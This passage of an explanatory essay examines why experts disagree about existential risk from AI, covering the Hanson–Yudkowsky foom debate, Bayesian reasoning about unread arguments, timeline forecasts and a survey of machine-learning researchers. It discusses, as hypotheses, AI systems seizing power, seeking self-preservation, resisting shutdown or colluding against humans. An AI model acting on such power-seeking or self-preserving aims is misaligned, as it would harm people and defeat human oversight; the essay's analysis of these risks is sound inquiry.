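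The word "intelligence" caused similar trouble. Shapira thinks intelligence is a single dimension that engineers can push far beyond the human level inside one mind. When Hanson was asked whether there was much room above human intelligence, he said there was "enormous headroom in capacity", but he wouldn't single out intelligence as the part that mattered. He thinks humans outdid other animals because of culture, which let them collect and spread innovations.

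Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "culture". Hanson defined it as the capacity to watch others, work out which things are worth copying, and copy them successfully. Shapira took this to mean being good at copying, and wondered how an ape that copied physicists could invent relativity. But working out what is worth copying takes a good deal of what most people call intelligence. The underlying disagreement was over whether one system could improve enormously by itself or would have to grow along with the rest of the economy. Shapira pointed out that a new idea could spread through a single giant AI system in under a millisecond, which matters if Hanson is right that spreading innovations was the slow part of past growth.

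### Who has to make the case?

Near the end of the debate, Hanson said he still wasn't clear about the scenario that worried Shapira most, except that it wasn't the one he had expected. He suggested that Shapira write a short essay about it. Shapira responded in the commentary with a point he credited to Yudkowsky, that pessimists hold the simple default position and can only answer each critic's particular objections. Shapira's default position is that people are close to building superintelligent AI but not close to knowing how to control it. He was therefore waiting for objections while Hanson was waiting for him to make a case, which helps explain why listeners told Shapira the debate had felt more like an interview.

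Hanson's default advice is to wait. He told AI Impacts that he would say the same about most problems, and he thinks somebody has to argue that AI is an exception.

Shapira attacked Hanson's method. Hanson expects to see trouble coming in economic data, above all in the share of jobs that AI takes over. Shapira asked whether anyone who relied on past trends would have foreseen the rise of humans, who took over the niches of one species after another. Hanson thought that an observer of early human culture might have predicted faster growth, though probably not the timing of its sudden jumps. He admitted that much about AI was hard to predict, but told Shapira, "you'll have to make the argument why uncertainty translates into a 50% chance" of everyone dying within a generation.

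Hanson and Shapira had each found a weakness in the other's position. If Hanson's method could miss a change as large as the rise of humans, it can't justify a figure below 1 per cent. But showing that a method could miss a disaster isn't evidence that the disaster will happen, so Shapira still needed another reason for 50 per cent.

People who disagree about what counts as evidence will judge the same reply differently. LeCun told Bengio that, without even the beginnings of a design for intelligent autonomous machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." He meant that they were theorizing too far ahead of anything an engineer could examine. Russell thought they didn't need a design, because his argument applied to any system that pursues a fixed goal and gets better at it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* describes a similar complaint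 from a public debate in 2023, in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell seemed to dismiss talk of existential risk from AI as "ungrounded speculation" because earlier fears had come to little. A pessimist who answers that complaint with more theory is using the kind of argument the critic already distrusts.

Much the same thing happened over SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who objects to regulation based on "almost entirely speculative risks" and says he has never heard a persuasive argument that it would be too late to act once there was evidence. It sets this beside a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander, who was answering a different question about the bill and compares this kind of objection to opposing nuclear safety rules because no plant has melted down yet. Alexander's comparison answers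 anyone who thinks a danger must do harm before people prepare for it, but Ball could accept it and still say there will be warning signs in time. Nuclear engineers could also use tested physics to calculate what would happen in a meltdown, and there is nothing comparable for an AI takeover.

### Hanson's "us and them"

Hanson has also offered a psychological explanation. He noticed that the two sides tended to talk past each other, so he invited people to discuss AI risk with him and posted more than a dozen of the conversations. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), he concluded that the best single explanation for people's opinions was how far they "other" the AIs, treating them as an alien "them" opposed to a human "us".

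People who favour their own race, sex or nation tend to think worse of outsiders' motives and to believe that each group has a fixed essence. Hanson thinks the same happens with AI. Those most partial to humans, he says, expect human values to change slowly and stay close to some human core. They attribute peace to goodwill, while he attributes it to law and competition. They also expect AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. He argues that partiality explains why these opinions go together, which would otherwise be puzzling.

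Someone who believes that training often gives AI systems unintended goals will naturally expect them to differ from humans, deceive people and be dangerous, even if that person feels warmly about machines. So it wouldn't be very puzzling if these opinions went together. Hanson doesn't measure how closely they do, and he concedes that people may "other" AIs because they see differences, as well as see differences because they "other" them. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum may make him less horrified by strange styles of thought, though that doesn't obviously make him wrong.

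One reader of Hanson's post accused him of psychologising legitimate concerns. Another asked how any of this should change a forecast of human extinction. AI systems may still kill everyone even if every pessimist has exactly the bias Hanson describes.

One commenter suggested that Hanson had misunderstood what people were afraid of. Hanson assumes that future AI systems will have values that differ from ours, much as our descendants' values will. The commenter thought many pessimists expect systems with no values at all, and asked whether Hanson would welcome a future in which automated factories went on building self-driving cars after every human was gone. On that view, pessimists fear a future with nobody in it. This can't describe all of them, since many talk about what AI systems will value. But it shows how Hanson could be talking about rival peoples while a pessimist was thinking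 about runaway machinery.

Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* usefully turns the charge of prejudice back into an argument about what AI is likely to do. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill people, seize power or create a future without value. Hanson says it is not. If he is right, the extra fear is mere partiality, but a diagnosis of bias can't establish that he is right. Carlsmith also observes that pessimists such as Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about the welfare of AI minds and don't mind that they are made of silicon, which counts against the charge of prejudice.

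Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives little support for the crucial step in his argument. Hanson expects AI systems to think and act much like humans because people will design them to do jobs that humans do now. Carlsmith replies that a system can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and that laws protecting humans may not hold once AI systems have most of the hard power.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it had left out Hanson's best point, which challenges the pessimists' common assumption that AI systems will act as one side against humanity. AI systems might have no more reason to unite than clever people do. Clever people don't band together against everyone else, though they might win if they did, because being clever doesn't give them common interests. Each AI system that a plotter approached could also expose the plot. Hanson's accusation of "othering" includes this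 specific reply to premise 3, and is far more useful for that argument than as a diagnosis of pessimists.

### When people want different futures

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone made the same predictions. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz's account of a conversation, AI Impacts founder Katja Grace tells Hanson that one change in values that would worry her is AI systems that just want to make profit. He replies that people already want to make profit. She says that people mostly want it for the sake of other things, such as being liked. Hanson was addressing whether the desire for profit was new, while Grace feared a world in which profit was no longer wanted for the sake of anything else.

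Hanson also argues that human values will change enormously even without AI, and that reason will have little to do with it, so people have no special cause to fear AI descendants. Carlsmith points out that someone who cares what the future is like could draw the opposite conclusion. If human descendants will also come to value things that are worthless to him, he has a second problem in addition to AI. Carlsmith feels some discomfort about controlling what future people value, and thinks Hanson is right to raise it. But people can't decide whether to accept such a future from Hanson's prediction alone.

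Bengio suspected a difference of this kind between LeCun and Russell. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be, because humanity was at stake. More evidence about coffee robots wouldn't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable.

### When a motive takes the place of a reply

Shapira asked Hanson whether it concerned him that OpenAI and Anthropic admit that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, won't be enough for superintelligent AI. Hanson said it didn't especially concern him, because almost any firm whose product some people consider risky wants to look concerned. This was a fair answer to the question as Shapira had put it, since he was relying on the companies' word and they had a motive to say what they did.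 But Shapira later gave a reason that doesn't depend on their word, which is that people can't rate an answer properly when the system understands the subject far better than they do. Hanson's point about the companies' motives doesn't address that argument.

Pessimists also explain claims by the interests of those who make them. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* quotes Daniel Faggella, who had recorded a conversation with Hanson, as saying that AI companies will tout safety out of self-interest, as oil companies tout cuts in emissions. So one person uses the companies' interests to explain why they admit to a danger, and another uses them to explain why they promise to deal with it. The explanation fits both statements, so it can't help anyone decide how dangerous the technology is. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he lists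 "existential risk" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. This shows what sort of people he thinks the pessimists are, but it doesn't refute any of the five premises.

People can also attribute a disagreement to the other side's failure to understand. Before the exchange on Facebook, Russell had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun was "simply and mathematically" wrong about machines and self-preservation, and that people had explained it to him in very simple terms. LeCun replied in the thread that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. Explaining the coffee robot again would not have answered that objection.

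## Is it reasonable to reject a detailed argument without examining it?

Few outsiders have read Carlsmith's report or the 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, yet many reject the pessimists' conclusion, which pessimists find maddening. But nobody has time to examine every detailed argument for a strange conclusion, and most people reject the 9/11 truthers' case without examining its claims about the buildings. Whether outsiders can reasonably dismiss the pessimists' arguments in the same way depends on how much weight someone should give an argument they haven't read, and on how likely its conclusion seemed to begin with.

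### What an unread argument is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 5 per cent, for example, becomes odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an outsider hears that a committed group has produced an impressive case for an unusual view, with long reports and an answer to every obvious objection. She hasn't read any of it. She thinks such a group would produce a case this impressive with probability 0.9 if the view were true and 0.3 if it were false, since clever people can make even a false view look good if they work on it for years. The first probability is three times the second, so just learning that the case exists should triple her odds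 that the view is true. If she began at 0.1 per cent (odds of 1 to 999), she rises to about 0.3 per cent, and if she began at 5 per cent, to about 14 per cent.

Then a hostile expert searches the case for a fatal mistake. The outsider thinks the probability that the expert finds none is 0.6 if the view is true, since people sometimes argue badly for true things, and 0.06 if it is false. If the expert finds none, the outsider's odds that the view is true therefore increase tenfold.

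| Starting probability | After learning that the case exists | If the case survives the check | If the case fails the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% | 6% |

For someone who starts at 0.1 per cent, the unread reports hardly matter, and she can reasonably get on with her life. But she can't say that checking them would be a waste of time. If the reports held up, her odds would rise much more than they did when she learned the reports existed, and if they didn't, most of that earlier increase would disappear.

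If one outsider starts by giving the view a 0.1 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 5 per cent, they can agree about every report and every check and still end up at 3 and 61 per cent. They could discuss the reports for months without finding their disagreement, because it is about the prior, the probability each gave the view before considering this evidence.

The example assumes a check that catches nearly every false case. A mathematician checking a proof may do that well, but someone checking a forecast about machines that nobody has built probably can't. If a false case would survive half the time, surviving the check multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it.

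### Why a sensible outsider might not look

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, is the best-known defence of not engaging with such arguments. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had once been a comet. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He broke this cycle by reading other crackpots. They were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted his and one another's, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

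He pointed out that this follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound just as good to him as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". The probability that he finds an argument convincing is the same whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should stay at his prior, even after reading the whole book and finding no mistake.

Alexander applies this defence only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise trusts his own reason. He thinks most people should apply it much more widely, since a clever enough talker could persuade them of anything. He admits that people who lack it, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

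His advice is harder to follow for AI than for ancient history. Archaeologists agree about Velikovsky, so someone who gives up on judging the arguments knows whom to believe. But Bengio and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, so an outsider who distrusts her own judgment can't simply defer to the experts. The advice to "stay at your prior" also doesn't settle whether her prior should be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent.

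The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised a different worry in a 2023 essay on his scepticism about high estimates of AI risk. He suspects that selection effects shape which arguments people discover and spread. If a community pays bright people to look for reasons to fear AI and passes the best reasons on to newcomers, the newcomers will hear strong arguments whether or not the danger is real. There may be equally good objections that nobody had a reason to look for.

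Suppose the group in the worked example has so much talent and money that it would produce an impressive case with probability 0.85, rather than 0.3, even if its view were false. The case then multiplies the odds that the view is true by less than 1.1, and the outsider who began at 5 per cent stays close to 5 per cent.

Examining an argument also takes time. In 2023 the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk from superintelligent AI, but it took several months of reading and conversation (Nielsen 2023, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a comment reprinted by Astral Codex Ten that he gets emails every day from people with worthless theories about computing, quantum mechanics and now AI. He said he can't write 25,000 words to each of them, so he relies on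 a quick impression that the sender seems like an idiot.

### What it costs if nobody looks

The 25,000 words are Alexander's own writing on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people took for Covid-19. The academic and podcaster Chris Kavanagh had criticised him for weighing the evidence as though the question were open. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* with another story about his youth, which is in tension with the one about Velikovsky.

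As a teenager, he believed in a lost civilisation much like Atlantis. When he looked for the sceptics' arguments, he found them calling believers stupid or racist and saying there was no evidence. But he had learned to scuba dive and had seen what looked very much like underwater pyramids. It took him about five years to learn enough geology to understand how rocks that look artificial can form naturally. The sceptics were right about Atlantis, but nothing they said had helped him find that out.

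Ivermectin had the same problem on a larger scale. About thirty studies supported the drug, the first few meta-analyses found that it worked, and several countries adopted it. Alexander concluded that the results came from fraud, poor methods and selective publication, and perhaps from parasitic worms in some patients. Somebody had to go through the studies to establish that. People who told the public "there is no evidence" were right that the drug didn't work, but their statement was false, and anyone could check it.

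Refusing to examine an argument can also protect a consensus that is wrong or doesn't exist. In a calmer follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of a *New York Times* article saying that only 36 per cent of economists supported school vouchers, which implied that most opposed them. In fact 19 per cent opposed them, and the rest were unsure or hadn't answered. A reader who trusted the experts would have been wrong about what they thought. Alexander still advises people to trust experts over their own judgment in nearly every case. If an argument seems overwhelming in its details but looks from outside like a typical conspiracy theory, he suggests living with the discomfort for a while and looking for the strongest evidence against it.

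Pessimists add that the stakes are enormous. With roughly eight billion people alive, even a 0.3 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to about 24 million deaths on average, and a few years of expert checking is a small effort by comparison. This is a good argument for having somebody check, but it has two limits.

Anyone can invent high stakes. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens something so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to oblige his victim to pay. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander lists this among the arguments that people he knows can't refute but don't act on. Pessimists who claim a 10 or 90 per cent risk aren't relying on minuscule chances, but an outsider who starts at 0.1 per cent might fairly feel that they are asking her to act on one.

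The other limit is that examination is useful only if it can distinguish true cases from false ones. If it can't, the ratio is 1, and checking is useless however high the stakes. A person who can't follow the technical argument gains nothing by studying it longer. She does better to ask whether people who can follow it have tried hard to find flaws in it.

A busy outsider can reasonably decline to read the pessimists' case and say, "I haven't examined this, and it sounds unlikely to me," but she has no basis for saying "there is nothing to examine" when she hasn't read it. If everybody declines, society has a worse problem, because nobody can tell her whether the case holds up under examination. Public officials and journalists who tell others what to think about AI also have less excuse for not reading the case than a chemist or a shopkeeper does.

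### Where Hanson's low prior comes from

Hanson did examine the case for foom at great length, but his main reply is still a general one. He told Hanania that the pessimists must overcome his prior that such things don't happen.

Hanson offered an economic reason for it. A single innovation has usually made a modest difference to one region or industry, and the world's growth is the sum of many such innovations. Investors already look for the places where improvement is cheapest, and they put in money until the returns there are no better than elsewhere. Intelligence is no exception. A hedge fund that bought shares in the smartest companies, he said, wouldn't beat other funds. People already use computer code to improve computer code whenever that is profitable, and the result is the growth we see. A pessimist therefore has to explain where a sudden and much easier way to improve something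 important would come from.

That argument explains well why small differences in intelligence among existing firms don't bring huge rewards. It is less convincing about a system far outside the existing range, because investors equalise the returns on opportunities they know about, and almost nobody would have foreseen foom.

Hanson gave more evidence for small steps when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019. He called an innovation "lumpy" if a large part of the progress in its field arrives at once. The best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Citations to academic papers show much the same pattern in every field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of all citations. He conceded that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but thought it no lumpier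 than the advances of the previous seventy years of computing.

The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because a citation pattern that looks the same in every field may reflect how academics cite one another more than how discoveries happen. Hanson also conceded that lumpiness might vary in some deeper way that citations don't capture.

Hanson's method can also predict drastic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The transition would take roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

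He bases this on the long history of economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first change and about 67 times faster at the second. If the next change is of similar size, the doubling time will fall from fifteen years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson expects this explosion to happen across much of the world at once, and he doubts only that one small project would leave everyone else behind.

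A forecast based on two earlier changes is fragile, because two ratios give little evidence about how widely the third might vary or whether there will be a third at all.

### Yudkowsky's answer in 2008

When Hanson argued from this history in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky replied that a trend lasts only as long as its causes stay the same. The outside view judges a case by how similar cases turned out. Yudkowsky accepted it for ordinary matters such as how late a project will finish, because next year's projects will resemble last year's. But he thought AI that improves AI would be unlike anything in the record, so people had to take the inside view, which judges a case by its own details, and reason about causes, however roughly.

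One of his examples was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of chip speed takes them eighteen months, and that the engineers are then replaced by programs running on the chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and the whole infinite series three years. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but it shows how a steady trend can accelerate once its output feeds back into its cause.

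He also used the first nuclear reactor as an example. It was a pile of uranium in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, one stray neutron produces about a hundred in total and the reaction dies out. With an average of 1.01, the reaction grows until something stops it. A physicist who didn't know about neutrons and had watched the pile grow would have had no reason to expect one more layer to matter so much.

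Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was applying his own new abstractions to a distant event without first showing that they worked on familiar ones. Yudkowsky's ideas about "optimization" and "recursion" had passed far fewer tests than the physics of neutrons. Hanson thought that growth theory, despite its faults, at least had a track record.

They had found a real disagreement here, about bottlenecks. If the engineers who run on their own chips spend only nine of the original eighteen months thinking and the other nine building a factory, the second doubling takes thirteen and a half months and the third a little over eleven. No doubling ever takes less than the nine months needed to build the factory, so progress never becomes more than twice as fast. To get foom, the system must speed up nearly every step of its own improvement, including experiments and chip manufacturing, or find a way to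 improve enormously without them.

Economists now make the same point about AI and growth in general. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a paper from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, calls such steps weak links because the slowest task holds back everything that depends on it. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano told Mounk that AI may invent any number of cancer drugs, but each must still go through years of clinical trials. If a drug takes two years to invent and eight to test, inventing it instantly shortens the wait from ten years to eight.

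Weak links slow change but don't prevent it. Jones thinks that growth in the United States could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually removes almost all of them. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at the AI company Anthropic, thinks a growth explosion could follow within three years if AI research became fully automatic. An economist who understands bottlenecks can therefore still take Yudkowsky's feedback loop seriously, but will differ from Hanson about how many slow steps will remain in it.

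Bottlenecks in the economy also offer limited protection against an AI system that seeks power. Clinical trials slow medicine because companies obey the law. A system trying to seize a computer network wouldn't wait for regulatory approval, though it would still need factories and electricity, and would have to deal with people who fought back.

### What is AI a case of?

Even if both sides agreed to use the outside view, they would still have to choose a reference class. Hanson compares an AI project with firms and inventions, none of which has ever taken over the world. Yudkowsky, like Shapira after him, prefers to compare it with the arrival of humans, who spread across the planet and now decide which other large animals survive.

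The choice of which past cases to compare AI with can almost determine the estimate by itself. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the probability of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, then dividing by the number of trials plus two. If AI is like a thousand past technologies, none of which wiped out or disempowered humanity, this rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. If AI is like the one occasion on which a much more capable kind of mind appeared, and the older kinds lost control of their future, the rule gives 2 in 3.

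Neither number is very reliable. The first class contains many cases, but we can't infer much from washing machines and locomotives about something that may plan and act for itself. The second class resembles AI in the way that worries pessimists, but it has only one member, and nobody designed, tested or sold the first humans as people do with AI.

Someone who is unsure which comparison is right can give weight to both. If she is 90 per cent confident in the comparison with technologies and 10 per cent confident in the comparison with the arrival of humans, her estimate comes to almost 7 per cent, nearly all of it from the comparison she thinks is probably wrong. This makes very low priors hard to defend. To stay near 0.1 per cent, a critic needs to be almost certain that AI belongs with ordinary inventions, or to have a reason why the comparison with humans wouldn't imply much danger even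 if it were right.

Hanson has a historical reason to reject such an argument. He counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the three biggest innovations in human history. He wrote in 2023 that large parts of the world at the time grew together in each, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. Critics reply that each began in a small place. The descendants of a few thousand people in Africa replaced every other kind of human, leaving only some shared genes, and industry began in Britain when it had several million people.

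Both descriptions fit the facts, since "suddenly" and "the rest" can mean different things. Our ancestors took tens of thousands of years to replace the Neanderthals, which is slow by any human standard, but the Neanderthals still lost. The risk from AI depends on whether the older group can notice and respond in time. Neanderthals had no governments, laboratories or insurance companies to help them do this. Modern humans have all three, but they might have only a few years or months to respond.

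The cause of human success is also in dispute. Hanson told AI Impacts that the research suggests several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible, without any clear difference in its architecture. He takes this as evidence that intelligence has no single secret for one project to discover, though he said that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence him. But a pessimist can draw a more worrying lesson from the same improvements. If a few modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to cities and nuclear weapons, a few modest changes to an AI system might also have disproportionately large effects.

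An outside view based only on past technologies needn't be reassuring either. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026), a Nobel laureate in economics, compares AI with earlier technological change and concludes that it could concentrate global power enough to undermine vital political institutions. He wants people to work out AI's possible harms now so that they don't discover them too late. Hanson makes a similar comparison but mostly advises waiting.

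### "At least a century"

Hanson's forecasts are one test of his outside view. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

The estimate went back to 2012, when Hanson was asking experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, progress from start to human level would take two to four centuries. He trusted this more than the forty or fifty years that researchers gave when he asked them directly for a date, because their direct answers were inconsistent. In one survey, the dates researchers gave for most people losing their jobs were about twice as far away as those they gave for computers being able to do almost everything.

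He also explained why he didn't worry much about an early surprise. If human-level AI were equally likely to arrive in any year and the average wait were two hundred years, there would be a half-per-cent chance of it next year, which is high enough to justify preparing. But if progress consists of many small steps and people are only halfway, nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the second half will take slightly more or less time than the first, so the next five years are fairly safe. He said that working on the problem now would be like asking people in the year 1000 to build a field to study nuclear war.

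This reasoning depends on knowing roughly how far along AI development is. Hanson said that the best judges were people who had worked in AI for a long time, and that they all said "We're not close." He added that he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience who said otherwise.

By 2026, the experienced researchers whose judgment Hanson preferred to rely on had changed their forecasts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median dates by which researchers and other forecasters expect AI to be able to do most intellectual work, on an axis that ends in 2046. The forecasters include Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who have both worked in AI for many years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are also included, and they reject the pessimists' case for extinction, so people who don't fear AI can also expect it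 fairly early. The chart covers only people who had published at least two precise forecasts, and they may be more excited about AI than their quieter colleagues. Even so, Hanson could no longer say that experienced researchers uniformly think human-level AI is far off.

AI systems have changed too. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that treats AI risk as a priority, lists new evidence about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI of human level) might arrive. The evidence includes a surge in AI companies' revenue, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, and a graph from the research organisation METR. The graph shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at three and a half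 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gave at least sixteen hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer times.

Revenue is especially relevant to the argument with Hanson, who had told AI Impacts that each earlier AI boom rested on impressive demonstrations and that he saw no evidence this one was different. Money from customers is a different kind of evidence from demonstrations, and Hanson, as an economist, should give it weight.

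Hanson's forecast hasn't failed outright, since a century hasn't passed and nobody has shown that AI can do everything people can. 80,000 Hours notes that AI still has trouble running a business, and gives four reasons why the wait could still be long. But seven years after he spoke, a forecast of at least a century looks much too confident. The most likely mistake is in the extrapolation from 2012, which assumed that progress would continue at its old rate. Instead, money and computing power poured into the field, and the rate changed. An outside view based on an accurate past rate can still be badly wrong about the future if people start putting in far more effort.

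Hanson had also expected intelligence to come from many specialised tools. The record on this is mixed. The systems that surprised people are general, and companies train a single model to write code, translate and prove theorems. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his view that ability comes more from accumulating detailed content than from one brilliant insight.

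His view of the economy has held up much better. Jones notes that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, still put US economic growth at 2 per cent in October 2026. Garicano told Mounk that the amount of translation work hadn't fallen and the number of programmers hadn't dropped much, although AI can do much of the work in both fields. Anyone who watched only growth and jobs, as Hanson recommends, would so far have seen little sign of a revolution. The revolution may be smaller than it looks, or its effects on growth and jobs may come late.

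Hanson doesn't seem to have shortened his estimate much. In 2023, after seeing ChatGPT, he wrote of "the next few centuries". His more recent remark to Info-Tech that ems may be slow to arrive isn't quite a forecast about AI, since ems depend on brain scanning as well as computing.

### Fast progress and foom

None of this proves that Hanson lost the 2008 debate, though a pessimist might think so. He did badly at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, but the debate was about foom, and he could still be right about what happens after it arrives.

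Nothing like foom has happened so far. Several companies sell systems of comparable ability, and they catch up with one another within months. Hanson's picture of many competing projects fits the years up to 2026 better than the picture of a small team that suddenly discovers the secret. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does its own research, and the uranium pile also looked harmless until it reached the critical size. People still direct AI research, and 80,000 Hours says only that AI has "maybe" begun to build itself, so competition among companies now can't refute his argument.

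The shorter timelines should still raise Hanson's estimate of the near-term danger, even if his view of foom stays the same. The chance of foom in the next twenty years is the chance that AI becomes able to do its own research in that time, multiplied by the chance that foom follows if it does. Suppose a critic once put these at 10 per cent and 5 per cent. The chance of foom would then be half a per cent, within the "less than 1%" that Hanson gave Hanania. If the critic now thinks such AI is 60 per cent likely in twenty years and keeps the second figure at 5 per cent, his estimate rises sixfold to 3 per cent, though he has conceded nothing to Yudkowsky about self-improvement.

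## Do the critics fail to engage with the arguments?

An outsider may be justified in not reading the pessimists' case. Pessimists often say that most of their critics, including those who build AI systems for a living, have never properly encountered it. Severin Field and Vael Gates each questioned some of those people.

### What AI researchers know

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training in machine learning or at least a year's work in it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and about a tenth answered. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than one in ten did safety research, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

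Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from alignment research and four from ordinary machine learning. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
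| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all, but at least 37 per cent knew a little or more about it.

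These figures give the pessimists' complaint some support. Instrumental convergence is the main reason for thinking that an AI system with the wrong goal would seek power, and most of these researchers knew little about it under that name.

But a person can know an idea without knowing its technical name. Choosing the model that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. Plenty of people do this every day, yet 43 per cent of the sample barely knew the term. Similarly, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term for that idea well.

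The respondents weren't especially dismissive either. Among them, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but people tend to overlook this when they sort everyone into believers and deniers.

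### Does knowing the argument make people worry?

Respondents who knew the alignment terms were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. At most about 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent is about four people.

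Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation between familiarity and concern can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it, and people who think the first article they read is silly don't go on to learn the vocabulary.

The mix of respondents could also produce the correlation by itself. Suppose a survey includes 100 machine learning researchers whose familiarity with the term is unrelated to how worried they are. Their familiarity averages 1.5 on a scale from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (know it well), with a standard deviation of 1.2. Their agreement that people overstate the risks averages 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the survey also includes ten safety researchers who all know the term well and rate their agreement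 at 1.6, about the average for Field's safety researchers, the correlation across the combined group is about −0.22.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better suited to the question. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. One was by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superhuman AI soon. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

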